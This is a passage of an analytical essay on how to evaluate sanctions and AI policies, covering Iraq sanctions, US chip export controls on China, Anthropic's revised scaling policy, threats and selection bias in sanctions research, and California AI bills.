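The Council kept the embargo and attached new demands to it. Iraq had to return looted Kuwaiti property and account fully for its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. But Britain and the United States also announced that they would veto any loosening of the sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power. According to *How not to sanction* (Drezner, 2022), the first Bush administration hoped that hardship would move Iraqi generals to overthrow him, but deliberately did not say so. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made regime change the stated policy of the United States.

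By late 2002 the second Bush administration had lost faith in sanctions even as a way to contain Iraq, and in 2003 it invaded. Investigators then learned that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes during the 1990s. In 2004 George Lopez and David Cortright, two specialists on sanctions, argued that the embargo had worked after all, because it had kept Iraq's army weak and blocked materials needed for such weapons.

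| Aim | Where the aim appears | Verdict on the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from Kuwait | Security Council, 1990 | Failure on their own; Iraq left after a war |
| Verified disarmament | Security Council, 1991 | Iraq disarmed but never convinced others that it had |
| Removal of Saddam Hussein | Veto threat in the 1990s; American law in 1998 | Failure; an invasion removed him |
| Containment of Iraq's military | Running through the policy; the main defence of it after 2003 | Largely a success |

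Drezner classes the Iraq sanctions as a catastrophic failure, which he defines as a case with heavy side effects and no observable concession. The claim of no concession is doubtful, because Lopez and Cortright, whom he cites, credit the sanctions with making Iraq accept inspections and give way on its border with Kuwait. The classification depends on whether one counts those concessions or only the full accounting that Iraq never gave.

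Estimates of the sanctions' human harm changed as well. In 1995 two researchers extrapolated from a survey in Baghdad that the sanctions had killed 567,000 children, and Tony Blair later used the figure to argue for the invasion. Later research found that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the surveys and that infant mortality had probably not risen significantly. Someone who scored the policy in 1999 would have been wrong about both its benefit and its human harm.

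This goal drift confused historians, and it also made a deal less likely, because a government that expects sanctions to continue until it falls gains nothing by meeting the official demands. Drezner thinks the unspoken aim of regime change cut the chance of a deal to zero. He finds the same fault in the American sanctions on Iran after 2018, when the secretary of state made twelve demands, eight of them unrelated to the nuclear programme that the earlier deal had covered.

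### Scoring several aims at once

Jones and Portela assume a sanction can have several aims, and sort them by whether they concern the target, the sender's own public and politics, or the wider international system. In their account, Britain's sanctions on Rhodesia had more to do with satisfying African governments and keeping the Soviet Union out than with any expectation of majority rule. They would have evaluators measure each aim separately, with evidence suited to it. For instance, opinion polls can show whether a sanction pleased voters, while finding its effect on other governments takes detailed historical work. Jones and Portela also reject always ranking the target's compliance first, because senders do not always do so.

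Scoring a policy against several aims seems to invite evaluators to find one it has met, and Jones and Portela recognize this danger. If a government imposes sanctions to signal disapproval, it achieves that aim just by imposing them. Jones and Portela suspect that recent research counts such aims partly to defend sanctions against their critics, and they note that a large study of UN measures found more success at signalling and constraining than at changing behaviour. They argue that when sanctions rally allies but fail to change the target's behaviour, we should be concerned about why the target's people are suffering rather than celebrate a partial success.

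Other proposals concern what governments should write down beforehand. Drezner wants them to decide at the outset whether they mean to coerce or to contain, because coercion needs a clear demand and a believable promise to lift the sanctions, while containment can run for decades. He would also put an expiry date in every sanctions law, so that legislators have to argue for it again. *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, a paper by Sabatini and Isard (2025) for the London think tank Chatham House, recommends a limited public objective from the start, a metric that covers unintended effects as well as success, and a "plan B" that can include a change of goals.

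A government that follows Drezner's and Chatham House's advice leaves a record that evaluators can use with Jones and Portela's method. But governments have not often followed it. Sabatini and Isard report that a plan by Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, for regular reviews of American sanctions was dropped as the sanctions multiplied.

### When a new aim is a lesson learned

Governments should sometimes change their aims, which makes a plan B that permits new goals awkward to judge. Baldwin at first objects to changing the goal. If someone asks how to cross a river, he writes, advising them to stay on this side is "a redefinition of success". But he admits in a footnote that most goals are means to higher ones. A president who asks how to win the Vietnam War might do well to reconsider whether winning serves the national interest.

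That footnote suggests how to tell learning from drift. A change of aim counts as learning if the higher purpose stays the same and new evidence shows that the old aim served it badly. It is drift if the purpose changes without anyone defending the change, or if officials drop an aim because they are failing to meet it. Since officials will describe both as learning, an evaluator should check whether the reason for the change already existed when they set the original aim. An evaluator should also check whether the new aim is harder to fail, and whether anyone recorded a result for the old one before dropping it.

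### What chip controls were for

The October 2022 rule had a military and security purpose. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had set out a broader aim in a speech, arguing that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Yellen narrowed the aim again in April 2023, when she said such measures were not designed to win a commercial advantage or hold back China's economic modernisation.

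In October 2023 the Commerce Department kept the military purpose but lowered its technical limits, because Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the old ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a far wider rule, which covered most of the world and was also meant to steer the building of advanced AI towards the United States and its allies. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule.

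Officials then quickly added new purposes. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but it reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In August the government arranged to take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

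On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with about six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. He promised to protect national security and also cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The Commerce Department wrote the case-by-case approvals into its rules in January 2026. In November 2026 it tightened controls with its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

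Take one imaginary licence under the H200 policy, for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and score it against these aims.

| Aim | Status | How the sale scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep computing power from China's military and security services | Stated in 2022 | A loss, unless the conditions on buyers really keep the chips out of their hands |
| Keep the largest possible lead | In a speech in 2022, but not in the rule | A loss, unless China would have made or rented equal chips anyway |
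| Keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips | Stated in 2025 | A gain, if the buyers order fewer Chinese chips |
| Earn money for American companies and taxpayers | Stated in 2025 | A gain, with $750 million for the government |
| Obtain concessions in trade talks | Partly stated in 2025 | It depends on what Beijing gave in return |

The sale counts for the policy in some rows and against it in others, so changing the aim can change whether it counts as a leak or an achievement. Similarly, if the controls as a whole have reduced the computing power available in China, which is a separate question about trends, they score well against the aims of 2022 and badly against the aim of selling more chips. The aim in the last row also puts them in another of Pape's categories, because a control that Washington will trade for magnets is no longer a pure embargo. The lack of a Chinese concession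 would then count as a failure.

Two of the changes, those of October 2023 and November 2026, look like learning rather than drift. Officials discovered that the controls could be avoided, first with redesigned chips and then with rented ones, and closed each gap for much the same purpose as before.

Lutnick's argument about dependence could also reflect learning, because it is about how to keep a lead. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers lose the customers and income they need to catch up. Orders for Chinese chips would be a good way to test this. But the argument does not explain the 25% share. Revenue and jobs are different aims from the one announced in 2022, and the administration has not shown how much military risk they are worth.

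With so many aims available, a defender of the policy could also claim success after almost any result. If Chinese companies buy large numbers of H200s, the defender can say the policy promoted exports, and if Beijing tells them not to buy, that it limited China's computing power. Pape's complaint about Baldwin applies well here. Officials could fix this by saying before the sales which result would count as a failure.

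### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company commitments also change over time, and they are easier to change than laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. It also hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to solve safety problems.

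The first version of the promise already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Under a broader exception added in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

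In February 2026 the third version dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. It added that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest security standards.

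The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It calls for regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The company would still consider a delay, but only if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, called the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change mainly as a matter of trust. If a company drops a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, he argued, outsiders have less reason to believe the next one.

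A hypothetical example shows that Anthropic's main argument can be right. Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the total hazard, and one of them pauses. If nobody replaces its work, the hazard falls by 20%. If competitors take over three quarters of that work, the hazard falls by only 5%. If their carelessness also makes the work they take over one and a half times as dangerous, the hazard rises by 2.5%. Nobody has measured how much work competitors would take over or how much more dangerous they would make it. The calculation also omits the pause's effect as a signal to governments. In Baldwin's terms, its cost would make the signal credible, and probably far stronger than another report on risk.

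The score also depends on the aim here. The policy failed in February 2026 as a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind, even if the company had kept to it until then, because such a promise matters most when competitors do not stop. The policy did better as an attempt to spread safety frameworks, since most leading developers now have one, although a coder using Pape's criteria would ask what else had led them to adopt one. The current aims of publishing risk reports and pressing for common rules are much easier to meet.

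Some critics infer that Anthropic has an unstated aim, which is to stay at the frontier and make money there. Dropping the promise was plainly a success if judged by that aim. But Anthropic has long argued in public that a safety-minded company should be among the leaders, so its commercial interest and its stated theory of safety both gave it reason to drop the promise. The decision alone can't show which reason was decisive, though internal documents from before it might.

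It seems fairest to call Anthropic's change of policy partly learning. The stated higher purpose, lowering the risk of catastrophe, is the same, and the company knew much more in 2026 than in 2023 about the difficulties with testing and the slow pace of legislation. But it already had competitors when it made the original promise, and it wrote escape clauses with reckless rivals in mind. The revised policy is also harder to fail, because the company itself judges whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant. For these reasons, it also seems fairest to record the original promise as abandoned rather than replace it with the new one.

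California's SB 53 now helps with such records by requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An evaluator can then close the entry for the old commitment with a date, a result and the company's reasons, and open a separate entry for the new one.

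## Threats and anticipation: the cases that never enter the record

Governments often threaten sanctions before imposing them, and if the threat works, they don't need to impose them. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott included threats in their definition of a sanction, but Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found only five episodes in their 1990 edition that ended at the threat stage. The coders had scored four of the five as complete successes. Elliott told Drezner that the team had missed many others.

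The familiar success rates for sanctions, a third and 4%, therefore come almost entirely from disputes where a threat had already failed or nobody had recorded one. If targets often give in to threats, those rates are too low. Records of AI laws could have a similar gap, because a company can change its plans while a bill is still in committee.

### Why a target might give in early

The argument comes from game theory, the study of how people or governments make choices when they have to anticipate one another. A target that would give in to sanctions can avoid them by giving in to the threat, so a target that ignores the threat is more likely than average to withstand the sanctions. Smith (1995) built an early model of this kind in *The success and use of economic sanctions*, and wrote that if the threat is enough, "one may never actually see the sanctions at all".

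Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, set out a simple sanctions game that Morgan developed with Anne Miers in 1999. The game starts after the sender makes its threat. The target either gives in or holds out. If it holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions. If the sender imposes them, the target has one more chance to give in.

Let v be the value of the disputed issue to the sender and c the sender's cost if the sanctions last. Let V and C be the same quantities for the target. If the target gives in soon after the sanctions start, the sender pays only a fraction b of its full cost, and the target a fraction a. The table uses illustrative numbers, with b = 1/2 and a = 1/6. Sanctions that last would cost a weak target 60 and a tough one 24.

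| Outcome | Sender | Weak target | Tough target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in to the threat | v = 35 | 0 | 0 |
| The sender backs down | 0 | V = 30 | V = 30 |
| Sanctions begin and the target gives in | v − bc = 30 | −aC = −10 | −aC = −4 |
| Sanctions begin and the target stands firm | −c = −10 | V − C = −30 | V − C = 6 |

A weak target would rather give in than endure sanctions once they begin, while a tough target would not give in at any stage.

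If the sender could tell weak targets from tough ones, it would never impose sanctions. A weak target would know the sender was going to act and would give in at once. A tough target would stand firm, so the sender would back down or make no threat.

Sanctions occur in this model because the sender can't tell. A weak target can pretend to be tough and hope that the sender backs down, so the sender has to carry out some of its threats. But if the sender carried out all of them, no weak target would pretend, and every sanction would hit a tough target and fail. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both therefore act unpredictably. If a share p of targets is weak, here 55%, then

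- a weak target holds out with probability c(1 − p) / ((v − bc)p) = (10 × 0.45) / (30 × 0.55) ≈ 0.27;
- the sender carries out a refused threat with probability V / (V + aC) = 30 / 40 = 0.75, using the weak target's values.

Out of 100 targets, 55 are weak, and about 40 of these give in to the threat. The other 15 and the 45 tough targets hold out. Sanctions imposed on these 60 therefore succeed 25% of the time, although 55% of all targets would give in to a sanction.

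Other theorists explain the failed threats differently. In Drezner's own model, both sides have full information, but a target that expects further disputes with the sender may refuse because conceding now would weaken it later. The political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou assume that neither side knows how determined the other is. All of them predict that threats succeed more often than the sanctions that follow.

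### One hundred threats

To keep the counting simple, suppose the sender carries out its threat whenever a target refuses to concede. It threatens 100 targets, and 40 concede. It then sanctions the other 60, and 15 of those concede.

Two researchers can both count correctly and find different success rates. One who studies only imposed sanctions finds 15 successes in 60 cases, or 25%, while one who studies all the threats finds 55 in 100, or 55%.

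But some of the 40 early concessions may have had nothing to do with the threat. A government that has already decided on the change, as India had in 1965, concedes quickly because it loses nothing by doing so. If 20 of the 40 would have conceded anyway, and the sanctions caused all 15 of the later concessions, then threatening and imposing sanctions changed the outcome in 35 cases out of 100. The researcher with the more complete data is then further from the truth, with an estimate 20 percentage points too high, while the estimate that ignores threats is 10 points too low. If 30 of the 40 would have conceded anyway, the true figure is 25%, and the researcher who ignored threats is right by accident.

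Pape's test of whether anything else explains a concession better is harder to apply to threats than to sanctions. Drezner notes that episodes that end with a threat may be too short to produce many documents, and that governments are likely to classify those that exist. The target does not want to be seen giving in, and the sender may want to protect its victory, hide that it backed down or avoid embarrassing an ally.

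### What the records of threats show

Drezner looked for disputes in which the threats were public. American law sets out formal procedures for threatening other countries over trade barriers, workers' rights and environmental protection, and other scholars had already recorded the results. He collected 195 episodes, mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s, and counted one as a success only if the target did what it had promised.

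| Type of dispute | Success when the US threatened but did not impose | Success when the US imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Workers' rights | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions in every row, although the difference for trade barriers falls just short of the usual standards of statistical significance. The 25-point gap in the bottom row understates the difference, because the United States imposed sanctions most often in environmental disputes, where they also worked best, and this raises their overall success rate. The average gap within the three types of dispute, weighted by the number of cases, is about 35 percentage points.

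Many of the environmental targets that resisted the threat gave in within days of the sanctions, apparently because they had thought the United States was bluffing, which fits the game well.

Pape would object that these are not sanctions in his sense, since he excludes trade disputes. Drezner replies that if such disputes are easier to win, they should be easier to win both when sanctions are threatened and when they are imposed, so this would not explain why threats do better than imposed sanctions. The reply is sound, but it does not show whether the gap would be as large in a dispute over nuclear weapons, or how many of the 90 targets would have changed their laws anyway.

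Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, tried to correct the older data instead of collecting new cases. His 3,783 observations cover nearly every pairing of the United States with another country in each year after 1945. He used a censored probit model, which jointly estimates one equation for whether Washington imposes sanctions and another for whether the sanctions succeed. The model also estimates the correlation between the influences that the two equations leave out.

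That correlation was −0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unmeasured circumstances that made Washington more likely to impose sanctions also made the sanctions more likely to fail. After the correction, the estimated effect of the sanctions' cost to the target also fell by about half, and democratic targets turned out to be more likely to give in.

Drezner objected that this model has no threat stage, so it cannot show that the missing successes were threats. He also objected that it confuses success with duration, because Nooruddin counts a sanction as successful only in its last year. The embargo on Cuba therefore enters the data as a new failure every year. A further weakness is that the method needs some factors that affect whether Washington imposes sanctions but not whether they work. One that Nooruddin used, membership of the Soviet bloc, could easily have affected both.

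Morgan and Bapat lead the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) project, which records both when sanctions are threatened and when they are imposed. Its fourth version covers 1945 to 2005. Morgan and Kobayashi used the 625 cases in it that had a recorded threat and enough other information.

| Stage | Cases | Target gave in, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 625 | 134 (21%) |
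| Sanctions imposed after a threat failed | 285 | 93 (33%) |
| Whole policy, from threat to outcome | 625 | 227 (36%) |

In the other 206 cases, the target did not give in to the threat and the sender did not impose sanctions. Counted as Drezner did, the success rate is 39% for cases that ended without sanctions and 33% for cases in which the sender imposed them. The gap is in the direction he predicted but only a quarter as large as his. Counting threats together with imposed sanctions raises the overall success rate by less than four percentage points, from 33% to 36%. The omission of threats is a real fault in the older record, but on these figures sanctions still do not usually work when threats are included.

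Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments reason as the game assumes, and found almost no sign of it. In the game, for example, a sender should be less willing to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly, because a target that holds out against such a threat is probably tough. But senders were actually more willing to impose such sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi's results hardly changed when they left out trade disputes, counted negotiated settlements as successes or corrected for selection between the stages.

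Morgan and Kobayashi's measures are crude. For instance, they assume that a dispute matters especially to the sender only if it concerns international security. But Morgan helped to create the model, and they conclude that it gets the causes wrong, even though it correctly predicts that threats matter. They suggest that firms pay most of the cost of sanctions once, when they find new suppliers and customers, after which the target has little to gain by giving in.

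Findings about why some sanctions succeed can also depend on which other factors researchers include. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors proposed in earlier studies and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all, using 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 in an earlier version of TIES. Only a high cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

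Several other factors mattered at one stage but not the other. Offers of aid or trade concessions, for example, were associated with successful threats but had no clear relationship with the success of imposed sanctions. Bapat and colleagues suggest that this may be due to selection. A good enough offer settles the dispute before sanctions are imposed, so sanctions follow only the offers that failed. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions could wrongly conclude that such offers are useless.

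TIES also has gaps. Of the 510 imposed sanctions in the analysis, 178 had no recorded threat. In some of these cases the sender may have made its threat in private, and private threats that worked would not be in the data at all.

### Which cases count

*When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work* (2019), a review of the research, identifies the neglect of threats as the most notable dispute about selection. Including threats does not solve the selection problem, because governments also choose which threats to make. Baldwin lists five sets of cases that a researcher could reasonably study, and each has a rough counterpart in AI governance.

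| Cases that Baldwin says one could study | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Sanctions that a government used or threatened | Laws in force and bills that legislators introduced |
| Sanctions that it seriously considered | Also drafts that officials discussed and dropped |
| Attempts to influence another state by any means | Also subsidies, purchasing rules and private persuasion |
| Attempts at influence that it seriously considered | Also the ones it decided against |
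| Any dealings in which it could have considered an attempt | Every decision by a developer that a government could have tried to change |

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the sender in the earlier example had considered 50 more threats and dropped them all as hopeless. If those count as failures, its success rate falls from 55% to 37%. Conversely, some countries avoided provoking a threat because they expected one, and these cases would count as successes if anyone could identify them.

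Even the widest set of cases leaves out some states, because a state that is bad at resisting pressure may avoid dealing with other states altogether. Baldwin calls this the "hermit effect."

Baldwin argues that the record of sanctions can be biased in both directions. It overstates their effectiveness if governments impose them mainly where they expect to succeed, though he doubts that this bias is large, since governments may also choose sanctions because every alternative is worse. If researchers leave out routine trade disputes, where sanctions tend to do well, the record understates their effectiveness. Baldwin thinks such biases may even cancel out, but nobody has measured them all, and a researcher who corrects only one could make the estimate less accurate.

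### Companies that change before the law binds

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that from 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. Two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots that would take effect on 1 January 2026. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

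An evaluator who compared teenagers' use of the service in December and January would find little change and might conclude that California's law had done nothing. When companies comply early in anticipation of a law, a before-and-after comparison underestimates its effect.

Moving the starting date back to the first draft of the law would include the change, but also the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Parents had sued Character.AI over harm to their children, and the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. It also went further than California's law, which did not require it to shut minors out. Crediting the law with the whole change would probably overstate its effect, just as it would be wrong to credit the sender in the example with all 40 early concessions.

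Anticipation can also make a rule look stronger than it is. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies, expecting tighter American controls, had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery that year and $4 billion more for 2024. The new controls came in October. Early buying raises imports just before a rule and lowers the need for them afterwards, so comparing the two periods exaggerates how much the rule reduced the supply of chips.

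### Volunteers who were already careful

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test AI systems for dangers before release. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-4, which more than 50 outside experts examined before it came out in March.

Suppose that ten companies develop similar models and five of them sign such a promise. All five already used outside testers before signing, as did one of the other companies. The promise changes nothing, so after the signing 100% of signatories and 20% of the rest use outside testers. Comparing the two groups only at that point would make the promise appear to have raised the rate by 80 percentage points.

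Comparing signatories with other companies therefore tends to overstate the effect of a voluntary commitment. Comparing signatories with their own past removes this error and, in the example, correctly gives an effect of zero. But that zero applies only to companies that were already careful. It would seriously underestimate what the same duty could do if a law imposed it on the four companies without outside testers.

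### A bill that failed and a law that passed

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

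Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It mostly requires large developers to publish and report information. A researcher who studies AI laws in force will find SB 53 but not SB 1047.

If demanding bills fail more often than mild ones, the laws that pass are a misleading sample of regulation in general. Companies will seem readier to comply than they would be with a stricter law, and compliance will seem cheaper. Estimates based on these laws will probably understate how much stricter ones could reduce risk. One pair of California bills is too little evidence to show how strong this tendency is. Newsom also objected that the vetoed bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, an objection that has little to do with strictness.

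SB 1047 may have had effects even though Newsom vetoed it. On the day of the veto, he announced that a group of experts would help develop new rules, and Wiener drew on their report when he revised SB 53 in 2025. A fair account of SB 53 should therefore include the earlier bill, much as one of a concession should include the threat that came before it.

The bill's effect on what companies did is harder to determine. On 29 August 2024, as SB 1047 was clearing the legislature, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before release. Given the timing, the companies may have wanted to show that a state law was unnecessary, but both had promised outside testing in 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned the talks about four weeks before the announcement. Without internal records, a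 careful coder would have to code the case as indeterminate.

A database of AI interventions should at least include cases in which a rule was threatened or expected but never adopted. Its maintainers could open an entry when a legislator introduces a bill, keep the entry if the bill fails, and record what each company did while the bill was pending. This would take little work, since legislatures publish bills and votes, but it would miss the threats that officials make in private.

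### Rules that follow the danger

Governments and companies tend to act where they see a danger growing. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule out that it would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons.

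The models with the strictest safeguards will usually be the most capable ones, so a simple comparison is misleading. Suppose an older model without safeguards has a hazard of 10 units, and a new one would have a hazard of 30, which safeguards halve to 15. Someone who compares the two models as released finds that the new one is 50% more dangerous, and may conclude that safeguards are useless or even harmful. This comparison underestimates the safeguards' effect because they were applied to the model that was more dangerous to begin with. Nooruddin's negative correlation could have a similar cause, if Washington kept its sanctions for the most stubborn governments.

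The error goes the other way when a rule follows a temporary peak. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls also cover AI-generated voices. Such calls are likely to become rarer after a primary whatever the regulator does, so comparing January with March would overstate the ruling's effect. Comparing one primary season with the next would be fairer, although voice-imitation technology would have improved by then.

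## Observed trends: have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chip export controls have produced more data than any other AI intervention. Researchers can count chips, test models and record their release dates, and they have four years of figures since the first broad rule of October 2022. But to estimate the controls' effect, they need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them, and no other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison.

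### Finding a comparison for China

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group under a policy with the change in a similar group not under it. Suppose that one state makes hospitals test their AI tools, and diagnostic errors there fall from 50 a month to 40. In the neighbouring state, which has no such rule, errors fall from 45 to 42. The estimated effect is

(40 − 50) − (42 − 45) = −7.

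The rule gets credit for preventing seven errors a month instead of ten, because three would probably have disappeared anyway. The two states can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if

- errors would have changed by the same amount in both states without the rule (the "parallel trends" assumption);
- hospitals did not change their behaviour early, in anticipation of the rule;
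- the rule did not affect hospitals in the neighbouring state;
- nothing else changed the number of errors in only one of the states at the same time.

Synthetic control estimates the effect of a policy that covers a single place with no close match. The researcher builds a weighted average of places without the policy that closely tracks the treated place for years before the policy begins. Any gap that opens afterward is the estimated effect. The method requires a long record from before the policy, comparison places that the policy did not affect, and a treated place that is not more extreme than all of them. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher repeats the exercise for each comparison place as though it had adopted the policy. With nine comparison places, the real case can at best rank first out of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

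China fits neither method well. Suppose that before the controls China scored 60 on some measure of AI strength, the United States 100, and every other country 20 or less. A weighted average of other countries could reach 60 only if the United States had at least half the weight, but the United States imposed the controls and feels their effects too. The controls also have no single starting date. In 2018, Washington began pressing the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that the controls have since spread from chips and tools to cloud computing and, in 2026, to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

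Comparing China with the United States alone shows whether the gap between their models grew after the controls began. A change in that gap can overstate or understate how much the controls slowed China. If the controls leave more chips for American buyers, American models improve faster, and the gap grows by more than China slowed. But Chinese developers also learn from American models, so faster American progress helps them too and offsets part of the slowdown.

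The closest thing to a difference-in-differences study of the controls is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which measures how often developers copied the code of open language-model projects to work on it. Around major US policy events, the rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference amounts to about 131 extra copies a week for every thousand projects associated with China.

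Jin and colleagues rightly call this an association. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China, so Chinese developers had an extra reason to want open models at about the same time. But the difference was largest around rules that directly restricted computing power, which makes coincidence less likely. The study is good evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on, but it does not measure whether their models became worse.

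### How many chips China has

Chinese developers get advanced chips in four ways: they buy them legally, buy them from Chinese makers, smuggle them or rent them abroad.

Barath Harithas projected in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. China's total included 790,000 Nvidia chips sold before October 2023 that just met the first export rule. Another 1.9 million would be later, weaker Nvidia chips such as the H20, and Huawei would supply the remaining 1.9 million. Harithas left out smuggled and rented chips. He also assumed that Nvidia would deliver its chips as planned, but the US government blocked H20 sales to China for part of 2025.

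His Huawei figure is hard to reconcile with other estimates. McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites figures of 200,000 to 400,000 for Huawei's chip production in 2025. McGuire calculates that even 800,000 Huawei chips would have only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

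Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) sound much more worried in *The Lithography Loophole*. They expect China's chipmaking machines to be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, and it becomes a usable AI chip only when the maker joins it to fast memory, which China lacks. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Both sides could therefore be right, and an evaluator should count finished chips rather than dies.

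Smuggling is harder to measure because the people involved hide it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found evidence in indictments and news investigations that smugglers had moved the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch's median estimate of the total through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

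Trade records offer a separate way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Such gaps can arise innocently, for example when two countries classify the same shipment differently, but this one is large. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace chips through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

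In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of the computing power available to Chinese developers.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI counts the chips that Chinese companies own, while its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reports where chips have ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied the large systems they could find in public records, which they think make up 10 to 20% of the total.

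| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Bogaart and colleagues | Computing power that has reached China since 2022 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus rented chips abroad | About 14% (2.8 of 20 million H100s) |
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers in China, March 2025 | 15% |

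Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 3% of the world total, so adding it would raise the first figure to just over 8%.

All four shares are lower than the 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls. The controls don't account for the whole drop, though. The earlier revenue included chips for other purposes, and American demand for AI chips grew so quickly after ChatGPT that China's share would probably have fallen anyway.

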